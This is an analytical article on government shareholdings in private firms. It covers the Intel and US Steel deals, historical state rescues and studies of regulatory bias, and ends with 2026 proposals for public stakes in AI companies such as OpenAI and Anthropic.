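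Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, bought $5 billion of Intel shares in a deal that closed in December 2025. It had reason to please the administration, which, according to CSIS, lets it sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue. It also had a commercial reason, since it depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips and a working Intel foundry would give it an alternative. SoftBank agreed to invest in Intel before the government held any shares. The timing of these investments is consistent with both official encouragement and ordinary business.

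The rise in Intel's share price is poor evidence of government favour. Shares in two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also reached records in June 2026, and by November Arm had fallen 60%, Marvell 55% and Intel 60%. Investors seem to have been changing their minds about the whole industry. Intel's business was also improving, with data-centre revenue up 78% in the latest quarter.

Export rules and tariffs are the most obvious ways for officials to help Intel. The government's financial interests in these policies are mixed, because it owns part of Intel but also collects money when AMD, one of Intel's main competitors, sells chips to China. A tariff on imported chips would favour Intel over companies that manufacture in Taiwan, but the administration already wanted chips made at home before it owned any shares.

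*The Shareholder President* objects that the Intel deal had no emergency or authorising law behind it, no exit date and none of the safeguards used in 2008. It applies its ChemCo story to Intel and warns, as a hypothetical example, that the president could tell the Federal Trade Commission to approve an Intel merger.

The pressure that has come to light so far was applied to get shares, before the government owned any. Trump has also put pressure on Nvidia, in which the government holds no shares. In November 2026 he publicly urged its board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, and congratulated it when it did, according to Rosciglione (2026), in *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. This supports the article's concern about a president whom few officials can refuse, but it weakens the case that owning shares is what makes him dangerous to a company or its competitors, because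 he can hold back grants and export licences without having a tenth of the votes.

Intel itself warned investors of other risks in its August 2025 filing. It said that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws, and that 76% of its revenue came from outside the United States. It also said that other government bodies might want to turn their own grants into shares.

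### US Steel's golden share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed the US government's permission to buy US Steel. CFIUS, a committee of officials, reviews foreign takeovers for threats to national security, and the president can block them. The administration made clear that it would not allow this takeover without a golden share, so the government got the share in exchange for its approval.

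Lawfare reports that the share gives the government a permanent veto over listed decisions, including moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting or abandoning planned investments, and moving jobs. Under the charter that US Steel adopted for the takeover, Trump or someone he names exercises the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments exercise it afterwards.

Because the golden share carries no claim on profits, the government doesn't share in the losses its demands cause. Suppose officials want US Steel to keep a plant open at a loss of $100 million a year. Nippon Steel would bear the whole loss. If the government instead held 9.9% of the ordinary shares, it would bear about $10 million of the loss through its holding.

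In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois, then abandoned the plan, reportedly after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told its chief executive that Trump would use the veto. If the report is accurate, this is a clearer case of a government changing a firm's decision than anything documented at Intel since August 2025. A threat was apparently enough, so the public record contains no formal veto for a court or a shareholder to challenge. The reversal helped workers in Granite City, and Nippon Steel had accepted the terms to get the company. It also gave the state influence over which plants a steelmaker runs, which members of Congress had sought at General Motors.

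CFIUS has traditionally protected national security through contracts in which a foreign buyer promises, for instance, not to send sensitive technology abroad. Lawfare finds nothing in the law that stops the committee from asking for a share instead. A contract could also have covered plants and investment, but the government would probably have had to prove a breach after the fact, whereas a veto lets it block a decision in advance.

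There is no obvious way for the US Steel stake to end. The government can't sell it on the stock market, so it can't profit from a rise in the share price, and keeping the stake costs nothing. To end it, a future president would have to give up a power for no money, perhaps just before a plant closure. Germany and France also used their shares against foreign buyers, but those shares were worth money, which gave each government some reason to sell.

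### The rest of the portfolio

When CSIS described the new policy, it put the government's stakes at about $10 billion in total, most of it in Intel. By the end of July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations had counted $27.6 billion, and Intel's $8.9 billion was roughly a third of that. The government began with minerals, nuclear energy and chips, and has since added quantum computing.

In July 2025 the US government announced a deal with MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in the magnets inside missiles, aircraft and electric motors, and China refines more than 90% of them. The Defense Department took shares and warrants that would give it 15% of the company, making it the largest shareholder. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some of MP Materials' products and agreed to buy magnets from a factory the company planned to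 build.

That makes the department a shareholder, customer and price guarantor of the company at once. The contract sets out the favours to the company openly, and competitors without such a guarantee receive only the market price. But the shares are unlikely to be the motive for them. The department owns 15% of MP Materials, so the guarantee would be a poor way to make money: if it added $100 million to the company's value, the department would gain $15 million and private shareholders $85 million. The department wanted a supply of magnets that China could not cut off, and the stake lets taxpayers recover part of the cost.

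CSIS also discusses an $80 billion agreement from October 2025 with the reactor builder Westinghouse and two other companies. The administration agreed to help with financing, land and permits and to reduce regulatory obstacles. These terms create the conflict seen at TEPCO, because the government has promised to help a builder get its permits while also overseeing the rules that builder must meet. In Japan, ministers could not freely dismiss the commissioners of the regulator that kept TEPCO's reactors shut.

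CSIS argues that a government stake can persuade others to invest in mines and chip factories, which need more money than private investors will risk against subsidised Chinese competitors. It also says that taxpayers share in any success, as they do not with a grant. The Intel stake supports the second point, since it was worth nearly three times its cost after a 60% fall. However, the gain was partly luck, and Intel's other shareholders would have kept it if the government had simply paid the grants.

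### The legal basis and Congress

Almost no law expressly allows a federal agency to demand shares in exchange for a grant or a permit. According to Lawfare, the administration probably justifies its deals by reading broad language generously. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give "financial assistance" and make agreements on terms it considers appropriate, and the law neither mentions nor forbids shares. The Defense Production Act, which probably underlies the MP Materials deal, lets the president support production "without regard to the limitations of existing law", provided Congress has approved the money. CFIUS may impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk. Congress did expressly allow the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, to buy minority stakes when it created the agency in 2018.

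According to TechSpot, the Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly permits the Intel arrangement. That seems too strong, since the act doesn't address the point. Paisner argues that this silence means the arrangement isn't allowed. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring the Commerce Department to take shares or warrants from companies that received CHIPS grants, and the Senate did not adopt the amendment. This gives Paisner's argument only limited support, because declining to require stakes is different from forbidding them. The Biden administration decided against asking for shares partly because of legal doubts and partly because it expected most chipmakers to refuse the money and keep building in Asia. Intel was in a weaker position to refuse in 2025.

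Opponents have two other arguments. A 1945 law bars agencies from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" without specific permission from Congress, though a passive 9.9% stake hardly makes Intel an arm of the state. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress must clearly authorize executive decisions of vast economic significance. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls the shift from grants to shares potentially illegal and criticizes the administration for publishing few details of how its deals work.

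For a long time the administration's best protection was that nobody had both a reason and a right to sue. Companies that agree to hand over shares don't usually challenge their own deals. Lawfare suggested in August 2025 that a shareholder whose stake had been diluted might sue, and Paisner did about six months later. His case is only about the Intel deal, and a ruling against that deal would not affect US Steel's golden share, which rests on a different law.

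Lawfare suggests that Congress could forbid agencies to spend money on shares, or to make grants conditional on them, unless a law specifically allows it. If lawmakers want more such deals, they could pass a general law saying when the government may buy in and how it must manage the shares. Support does not divide neatly by party, since Sanders quickly backed Trump's purchase of Intel shares. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (July 2026) point to a Senate version of the annual defence bill as part of a growing push for government ownership, because it would give the Pentagon an equity portfolio. They want Congress to limit the powers that agencies already have.

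If Congress set an exit date, Intel's contract would not block it, because the company accepted that the Commerce Department may change the terms on its own to comply with future federal law.

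## How the cases compare and what studies of many firms add

Seven of the fifteen stakes in this table have ended. Governments still held the other eight at the start of December 2026.

| Stake | Taken | Promised end | Ended, or still held | Paid and recovered | How sold | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRI, Italy | 1933 | When its work was done | Ended 2000 | Bought shares at 60% above market value | Private sales, then break-up | No buyers for heavy industry, rearmament |
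| General Motors | 2008–09 | "As soon as practicable" | Ended December 2013 | $49.5bn in, $10.5bn lost | Flotation, buyback, trading plans | Managers wanted out, price below cost |
| Chrysler | 2009 | "As soon as practicable" | Ended July 2011 | $10.9bn in, $9.6bn back | Sale to Fiat | An industrial buyer |
| AIG | 2008 | "As soon as practicable" | Ended March 2013 | $22.7bn gained | Six share offerings | Price above cost |
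| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 2008 | A "time out", no date | Still controlled | $191bn in, $301bn in dividends | Nothing sold | Revenue, a $388bn claim to settle |
| RBS (NatWest) | 2008 | No date | Ended May 2025 | £45.5bn in, £35bn back | Blocks, buybacks, trading plan | Price below cost, fines |
| Lloyds | 2008–09 | No date | Ended May 2017 | £20.3bn in, £0.9bn gained | Blocks, trading plans | Price above cost from 2013 |
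| Lufthansa | 2020 | End of 2023, on conditions | Ended September 2022 | €0.3bn in, €1.07bn back | Small sales, then a block | Costly terms, price above cost |
| Bankia (CaixaBank) | 2012 | End of 2017, now 2027 | About 18% (2025) | €22.4bn in, €2.1bn from sales, over €10bn in shares | Two sales | Ministers moved their own deadline |
| Monte dei Paschi | 2017 | End of 2021 | 4.86% | €7bn in, €2.7bn from sales, €1.7bn in shares | Three blocks | No buyer in 2021, now a takeover bid |
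| Commerzbank | 2008–09 | "Temporary", no date | 13.3% | €18.2bn in, €2.8bn to recover in 2024 | One block | A foreign bidder |
| Chantiers de l'Atlantique | 2017 | "Temporary", no date | About 84% (2025) | About €80m in | Agreed sale lapsed | A foreign bidder, then naval value |
| TEPCO | 2012 | Conditions, no date | Over half the votes | ¥1tn in, ¥2.2tn in shares | Nothing sold | Clean-up plan needs ¥5tn |
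| Intel | 2025 | None | 433m shares, some in escrow | $8.9bn in, $24.9bn in shares | Nothing sold | No stated end |
| US Steel | 2025 | None | Golden share | Nothing paid | Cannot be sold | A permanent veto |

Most of these totals leave out what the governments paid to borrow the money.

### Quick exits and long holdings

Governments sold their entire stakes in Lufthansa, Chrysler, AIG, General Motors and Lloyds within nine years of acquiring them. In each case, either the firm or its main owner wanted the state out and could raise the money, or the state could sell for more than it had paid. Both were true of Lufthansa, and the German state sold its last shares in little more than two years.

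Most of the firms in which the state held a stake for a long time had either no such reason, as with TEPCO, or no money, as with Monte dei Paschi in 2021. A profit on the stake is not enough to make a government sell either. The US government has a profit on its Intel shares and has kept them.

RBS and Lloyds are the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, because the same body held both stakes for the same government. It began selling Lloyds shares once their price had passed what the state had paid. It began selling RBS shares about two years later, when they were still well below the state's purchase price. RBS was also the weaker bank, so the share price explains only part of the difference in timing.

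Fixed exit dates mattered less than the consequences of missing them. Germany, Spain and Italy each accepted a date, but only Germany met it. The three American rescues that ended had no date. The law behind them required the government to exit "as quickly as possible" but left the price, process and timing open, according to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research. Spanish ministers faced no penalty for delay, while Italy had to make concessions to the European Commission and has since sold far more of its stake than Spain has.

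Embarrassment about owning GM gave the Obama administration a reason to sell, but British ministers held back from selling RBS because the sale itself would be awkward. Commerzbank became a matter of national pride when a foreign bidder appeared, and the revenue from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave the US government a reason to keep them.

These cases are in the table because they are well known, and rescues tend to become well known when they are huge or go wrong. The table includes none of the 707 institutions that one American crisis programme covered. The features of the rescues also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Germany wrote terms that pushed it out of Lufthansa because it wanted to leave, so its exit may be due to that wish rather than to the terms. Fifteen cases are too few to separate the two, but larger samples help with some of the questions.

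### Control that outlasts a sale

Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, asked how much control governments kept after selling state companies to the public. They started with every company that an OECD government had sold through the stock market before 1997. They could trace the owners of 141, and paired each of these companies with a private firm of similar size, usually in the same country and industry.

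They counted votes along chains of ownership. If a government owns half of a holding company that owns 30% of an airline, they credit it with 30% of the airline's votes, the smallest stake in the chain. At the end of 1996 German public authorities directly held only 1.77% of Lufthansa, but together with shares held through a state bank, the railway, the postal bank and a Bavarian public bank, they had 50.7%.

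The state was the largest owner, with at least 10% of the votes, in 35% of the firms in 1996 and 30% in 2000. In the firms where it was the largest owner, it held about 52% of the votes on average in 2000. Counting only direct holdings gives an average of 37%.

Governments also kept special powers. Bortolotti and Faccio found the sale documents of 104 firms, and those for 65 firms included some kind of golden share. Counting both golden shares and large shareholdings, they concluded that governments still controlled 65.2% of the 141 firms in 1996 and 62.4% in 2000, a drop of four firms.

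Governments kept control in different ways. In Bortolotti and Faccio's sample, the state was not the main shareholder of any of the six Australian firms, but every one whose documents they found had a golden share. In Austria, the state remained the largest owner of nine of eleven firms. Governments kept more control in countries with proportional elections and less where regional governments had real power. Bortolotti and Faccio read this as a sign that fragmented politics leaves sales unfinished.

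The headline figure needs some discounting because it is based on a definition of a golden share broad enough to include a cap on how many votes any one investor may cast. Explicit powers, such as a veto over takeovers or a right to appoint directors, appeared in only 39% of the 104 firms. The number of firms with golden shares is also the same in both years, so the researchers seem to have assumed that powers written into the sale documents lasted. If any had lapsed by 2000, the later figure would be too high. The researchers also assumed that the 37 firms without documents had no golden share, which could make the figures too low.

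These firms had also belonged to the state, often for decades, before it sold part of them. A government that buys into a private bank in a panic has no such history of ownership, and may find it easier to sell its stake. By the same measure, the golden share in US Steel would count as government control, while the Intel stake, at 9.9%, would fall just short of the threshold.

According to a newer, broader count by the OECD, in 2018 the state was the largest shareholder of at least one energy company in 33 of 35 OECD countries, at least one financial company in 28 of 35, at least one airline in 10 of 35, and at least one carmaker in 7 of 34. The OECD also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that state-owned firms rose from a tenth to a fifth of the world's 2,000 largest companies in about a decade. Most of the growth came from emerging economies. In rich countries the state's share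 held steady, which is consistent with governments exiting slowly, but these figures do not track the same firms over time.

Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) concluded that privatised firms still under government control received financial aid more often than others. This is what the theory of soft budget constraints predicts, and it means that a partial sale may leave taxpayers exposed to the cost of future rescues.

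### The price of a telephone call

European telephone regulation in the late 1990s offers a way to test whether states favour firms they partly own. Regulators in many countries made the same kind of decision, and it moved money between the old national phone company and its rivals. When a customer of a new phone company called someone on the old network, the new company had to pay the old one to complete the call. Regulators had the final say on the price, and a high price protected the old company's profits.

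Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, collected these prices from 1997 to 2003 for the 15 countries then in the EU, for a total of 101 yearly observations. They compared each price with the state's share in the old company and with the regulator's independence. They adjusted for the proportion of people living in towns, where networks are cheaper to run, and for the general fall in prices over the period.

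The index of regulatory independence counted twelve safeguards, with some half points. Among other things, it covered whether the regulator's heads served fixed terms, whether parliament had a say in appointing them, whether its funding came from industry fees instead of the government's budget, and whether ministers shared its functions. The average regulator scored about 6.5. Austria's scored 1.5 in 1998, and Italy's reached 10.25 in 2003.

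With average safeguards, a wholly state-owned company could charge 0.38 eurocents a minute more than a fully private one, which was more than a third of the average price of 1.07 eurocents. Each additional safeguard removed about 0.34 eurocents of this advantage, so one more than average nearly erased it. In a simpler version of the calculation, the advantage was 0.46 eurocents and each safeguard removed 0.20, so erasing it took two or three.

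Safeguards for the regulator's independence made a measurable difference to the price only where the state held shares in the old company. This is the most useful result for judging bias, because if independent regulators were simply tougher, or worked in better-run countries, their prices should have been lower whoever owned the company.

The raw prices follow state ownership less neatly. In 2003 Britain and Denmark, where the state held no stake, had the lowest prices, at 0.44 and 0.45 eurocents. But the highest price, 1.43, was in Finland, where the state held only 19%, and the price in Luxembourg, where the state held 100%, was 0.82.

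The comparison is also mostly between countries, and a government that was slow to sell its phone company may have been slow to welcome competitors for other reasons. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for such hidden differences with a statistical stand-in for the independence score, but they built it by ranking the same scores, so it probably has much of the same problem. When they used only the first and last years, which left 28 observations, the effects were in the same direction but less certain. An earlier single-year study by Bauer also found higher prices under state ownership but no benefit from independence.

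Their paper raises a problem for temporary stakes in particular. A government about to sell wants a high share price, and can raise it by holding back the firm's competitors until the sale is over. Edwards and Waverman quote a remark attributed to Michael Beesley, an adviser on British telecoms in the 1980s, that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". The American tax notices for GM are consistent with this concern. A deadline for exit could therefore shorten the conflict of interest but make it worse in the final months.

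### Public polluters and their fines

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied whether regulators go easier on publicly owned facilities than on private ones doing the same work. Their sample included 3,102 American power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

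Their argument starts from what a manager loses by breaking a rule and what it costs to obey. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a city waterworks has to ask politicians for a higher water rate, which they dislike granting. If the city breaks the rule, a fine takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to serve, and nobody can credibly threaten to close the only waterworks in town. Public owners also have allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a fight over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption through legislation.

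*Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (Indiana University, 2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules and 20% more likely to commit serious violations. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 29% more likely to break the rules on testing and reporting.

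Some of these percentages describe small differences. In a typical year about 11% of the plants and hospitals were breaking some clean-air rule, so 9% more means roughly one extra facility in a hundred. The gap in testing and reporting is larger, and it is better evidence of how well the staff do their jobs, because a dirty river can cause a health violation but a missed sample is the staff's fault.

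The London School of Economics (LSE) published a comparison of public and private facilities that had broken the rules. Public plants and hospitals were only 1% less likely than private ones to be sanctioned at all, but 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action.

The true gaps may be larger than these, because states report too few water violations to the federal agency, and Konisky and Teodoro suspect that any bias in the missing reports would favour public utilities. But the gaps may also partly reflect poverty, since public hospitals and utilities may serve poorer places. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for facility size and for county income, poverty, unemployment and race, but a county average can miss a poor district. They also disagree with Wallsten and Kosec, who in 2008 reported little difference between public and private water systems.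 Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier figures do contain several differences.

### States that sell cigarettes

Tobacco is a harsher test because the product kills its customers and health rules directly reduce sales. At least 17 countries and Taiwan hold stakes in tobacco companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). Almost all of these countries have signed a World Health Organization treaty that requires them to keep the industry out of health policy.

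China comes close to the worst case. Its state tobacco monopoly has a seat on the committee that sets tobacco policy, and the government has repeatedly taken company employees to meetings of the tobacco treaty. Cigarette sales rose in China, Egypt and Laos between 2018 and 2023 while they fell worldwide. In Ethiopia the state owned the only cigarette maker, and parliament passed the bill on the treaty 11 years after the country signed it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists state ownership among the causes of the delay.

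Thailand also owns a cigarette company, but keeps it off the committee that writes health policy. The government raised cigarette taxes and required plain packets with graphic warnings. The company's sales halved between 2013 and 2022.

Case studies like these have the same weakness as the fifteen stakes, because journalists and researchers choose cases that make good stories. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries using an index of the tobacco industry's influence over government, from 0 to 100, and a score for anti-smoking policy, from 6 to 29. Countries that scored ten points higher on influence scored about 0.9 points lower on policy. A later comparison of 72 countries gave a similar result.

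Among countries that own tobacco companies, however, they found no reliable link between industry influence and policy. Ownership may change how the industry influences policy, but there could equally have been too few such countries to detect a link, and the estimate for them pointed in the same direction as for the rest. Either way, the result does not show that owner states control tobacco less than others.

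Selling the companies would not necessarily solve the problem. In the 1990s, smoking boomed in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their tobacco monopolies without effective health laws. Scott Hogg, a doctor who co-wrote one of the few papers on state tobacco firms, told The Examination that a government might use its control to reduce smoking. The model would be the Nordic alcohol monopolies, which limit shops and opening hours and ban discounts. People in most of those countries drink much less than the EU average. But those monopolies are wholly state-owned and exist to restrain sales, whereas a government with a minority stake in a for-profit company would have to answer to other shareholders.

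### What independent regulators change

The telephone prices are the only evidence here that measures the effect of independence, and they suggest that it can remove most of a state owner's advantage. The cases of Thailand's committee and the Japanese nuclear regulator that kept TEPCO's reactors shut also support this. In both countries, the state owned a large part of the firm that lost out.

The telephone study does not show which safeguard governments should adopt. Edwards and Waverman gave all twelve equal weight, and the results held when any one was dropped. They counted fixed terms but did not separately count legal protection against dismissal, which much of the American argument is about. Formal rules are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Britain's regulator scored 5.75, below average, although most industry experts considered it the most independent in Europe. Edwards and Waverman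 suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write more of it into law.

Independence also protects only the decisions the independent body makes. A telephone regulator could keep call prices fair while the finance ministry rescued the old company again or gave it a tax break. The public utilities Konisky and Teodoro studied sometimes won relief from legislatures and courts, and fixed terms for regulators could not have prevented that.

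### From a majority to a tenth

None of these studies follows a government that bought 5% or 10% of a firm that had always been private. Edwards and Waverman come closest, because they treated the state's share as a sliding scale from nothing to 100%. Their formula gives the extra price that a company could charge in eurocents a minute:

extra price = state's share × (2.618 − 0.344 × number of safeguards)

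| State's share | 4.5 safeguards | 6.5 safeguards (average) | 7.5 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.07 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

A 10% stake would raise the price by less than 4% if the regulator had an average number of safeguards, but by 10% if it had two fewer. So a small stake under a weak regulator could do more harm than a 50% stake under a regulator with one more safeguard than average.

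The small figures are extrapolations, though. In 1998 and 2003, the two years for which Edwards and Waverman list every holding, the only stake above zero and below 10% was Italy's. Italy's regulator also had the highest independence score in both years, so the data contain no case of a small stake with a weak regulator. The formula also implies, implausibly, that state ownership lowers prices when a regulator has more than 7.6 safeguards. A version that used only whether the state owned at least half of the company fitted almost as well, so the bias might appear mainly when the state has control.

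Most of the old phone companies had been government departments or state monopolies, and habits of deference may have survived the first share sales. The US government had no such history with Intel when it bought a tenth of the company, which is a reason to expect less bias from a new minority stake than the formula predicts.

Konisky and Teodoro's findings apply even less well to a listed company with a 10% state shareholder, which faces the ordinary pressures of a private firm. A public waterworks has no private shareholders or competitors and will not go bankrupt. The regulators in their study were usually federal or state agencies overseeing city or county facilities, so the regulator's own government had no money at stake.

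A fine also affects a full owner and a part owner differently. If a government fines a company it wholly owns $100 million, it pays itself. If it owns 10%, it collects $100 million and its shares lose about $10 million in value. The fine would cost the government money overall only if the company's market value fell by more than $1 billion. A ban or a delay brings in no income, so if a safety regulator holds up a product and the company loses $1 billion in value, a 10% owner loses $100 million. A small stake therefore gives a government little financial reason to spare a firm a fine, and a somewhat stronger reason to let a product through.

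Some governments have still helped firms in which they own only a minority stake. Japan owns just over a third of Japan Tobacco, and its foreign ministry complained when Bangladesh raised taxes that hit the company, according to The Examination. Bangladesh, which owns part of its tobacco industry, has drafted rules against the industry's interference but not adopted them. *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* (Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues, 2022) discusses that delay in the context of close ties between officials and the companies. State ownership may not explain either case, since those ties might exist without it and Japan's diplomats also help exporters in which the state owns no shares.

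Politicians may not assess a stake as a finance ministry would. Each one-dollar rise in Intel's share price adds as much as $433 million to the total that the president quotes as his profit. His interest in that total depends on how much credit he wants for the deal, and would not necessarily be smaller if the stake were 5%.

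## Proposals for government stakes in AI companies

In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each proposed that the American public own part of the firms that build artificial intelligence (AI), through shares held by the government or a state fund. By early December, Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and no AI developer had announced a deal to hand over shares.

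The proposed stakes in AI companies would be strategic, since the companies are not collapsing. The government would pay nothing for them. It released withheld grants in return for its stake in Intel, but it would not do the same for the AI companies.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and pays out or reinvests the returns for citizens. The fund would give everyone a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no investments. *AI*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington, cites reports that OpenAI might start the fund by donating some of its own shares.

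At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks to give the US government a 5% stake. The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would give similar stakes. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, attributes the industry-wide proposal to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The shares might go into Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, or into another scheme for ordinary households.

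OpenAI had reason to want the government on its side, because the White House was then deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Owners who give away 5% of a company break even if the company's value rises by 5.3%, and an earlier release might raise OpenAI's value by that much. An investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. But OpenAI had been proposing a fund since April, and in the week of the offer Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

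### Trump's partnerships

Trump said on June 5 that the government might take shares in the leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He described a "partnership" that would give the public "pieces" of the firms, and later that month he said it would make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). He did not specify the size of the stakes or their voting rights.

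Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes Trump's interest in AI stakes to an eye for profit and calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be $60 billion. On the day he raised the idea of the stakes, Trump said that he "should be a stockbroker", citing Intel.

The administration got its Intel shares through a law that subsidises chip factories. Axios expects a deal with the AI labs to need a new act of Congress. According to American Action Forum, Congress would have to create the fund, name an agency that may hold the shares, and set rules for selling them and spending the proceeds. Trump had called for a national wealth fund in an executive order of February 2025.

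### Sanders's bill

Sanders announced his plan in a New York Times article at the start of June and introduced the bill on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax on each large AI company of half its shares, paid in newly created shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The company would receive no money for them, so each old share would lose half its value.

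The tax would apply to companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Newcomers would owe it once they reached that revenue. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, also lists a ban on shared officers and directors.

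The shares would go into a fund run by a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would nominate seven commissioners from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Besides the chair and vice chair, there would be one member each for labour, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The law would require the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

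The commission would vote the shares and appoint directors to each company's board. Those directors would have to pursue the commission's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders could not sue them for doing so, or sue other directors who went along with them.

Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates from current share values that the payments could start at more than $1,000 a person. That would cost about $350 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

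### Since July 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has endorsed several ways of sharing the gains from AI. In one paper it argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments in advance, with priority for workers whose jobs AI threatens. It also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Sanders quotes that proposal in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* to support his own plan. But Tech Times reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of the talks about government shares, and in October Anthropic announced its own fund.

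Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay groups of people directly, but it cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so the government would get no shares and no say. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the pledge came amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI.

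Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (ABC News, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion. Some Americans already had an indirect share in the company because their public pension funds stood to gain from the flotation (Hornstein, *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*). The day after trading began, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that one of Anthropic's founders planned a large gift to Trump Accounts (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). In October, Musk had promised to give every child in America one share in his rocket company, SpaceX, the following year (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026).

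The administration itself turned to Nvidia. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) relays a Semafor report in which senior White House officials said Trump's comments about a stake "should be taken seriously". Trump had not yet put the idea to the company, and no size, price or timeline was public, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). By then the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). A stake in Nvidia would give the government a financial interest in every AI lab's spending, because Nvidia earns more when any of them buys more chips.

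| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | Size | Say in the company | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April and July | A public wealth fund or household accounts | 5% reported | None reported | Share wealth |
| Trump, June | The federal government | Open | Open | Share wealth, make a profit |
| Sanders, June | An independent commission | 50% | Votes and directors | Share wealth, slow and steer AI |
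| Anthropic, October | The company's own fund | 5%, may rise | None for the government | Share wealth |
| Nvidia, December | The federal government | Open | Open | Not stated |

Only Sanders set out to change how companies develop AI. He said that Americans must be able to "slow it down".

### How much control the shares would bring

A passive 5% stake carries no veto, and at Anthropic a 5% holder would have little influence even if it voted freely. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) describes who controls the company. The seven founders jointly own one special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The ordinary voting shares, including those sold to the public, have the other 49.9%, so their holders could not win a general vote against the founders even if they all voted together. Amazon owns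 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers that also own shares have separate contracts governing when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment.

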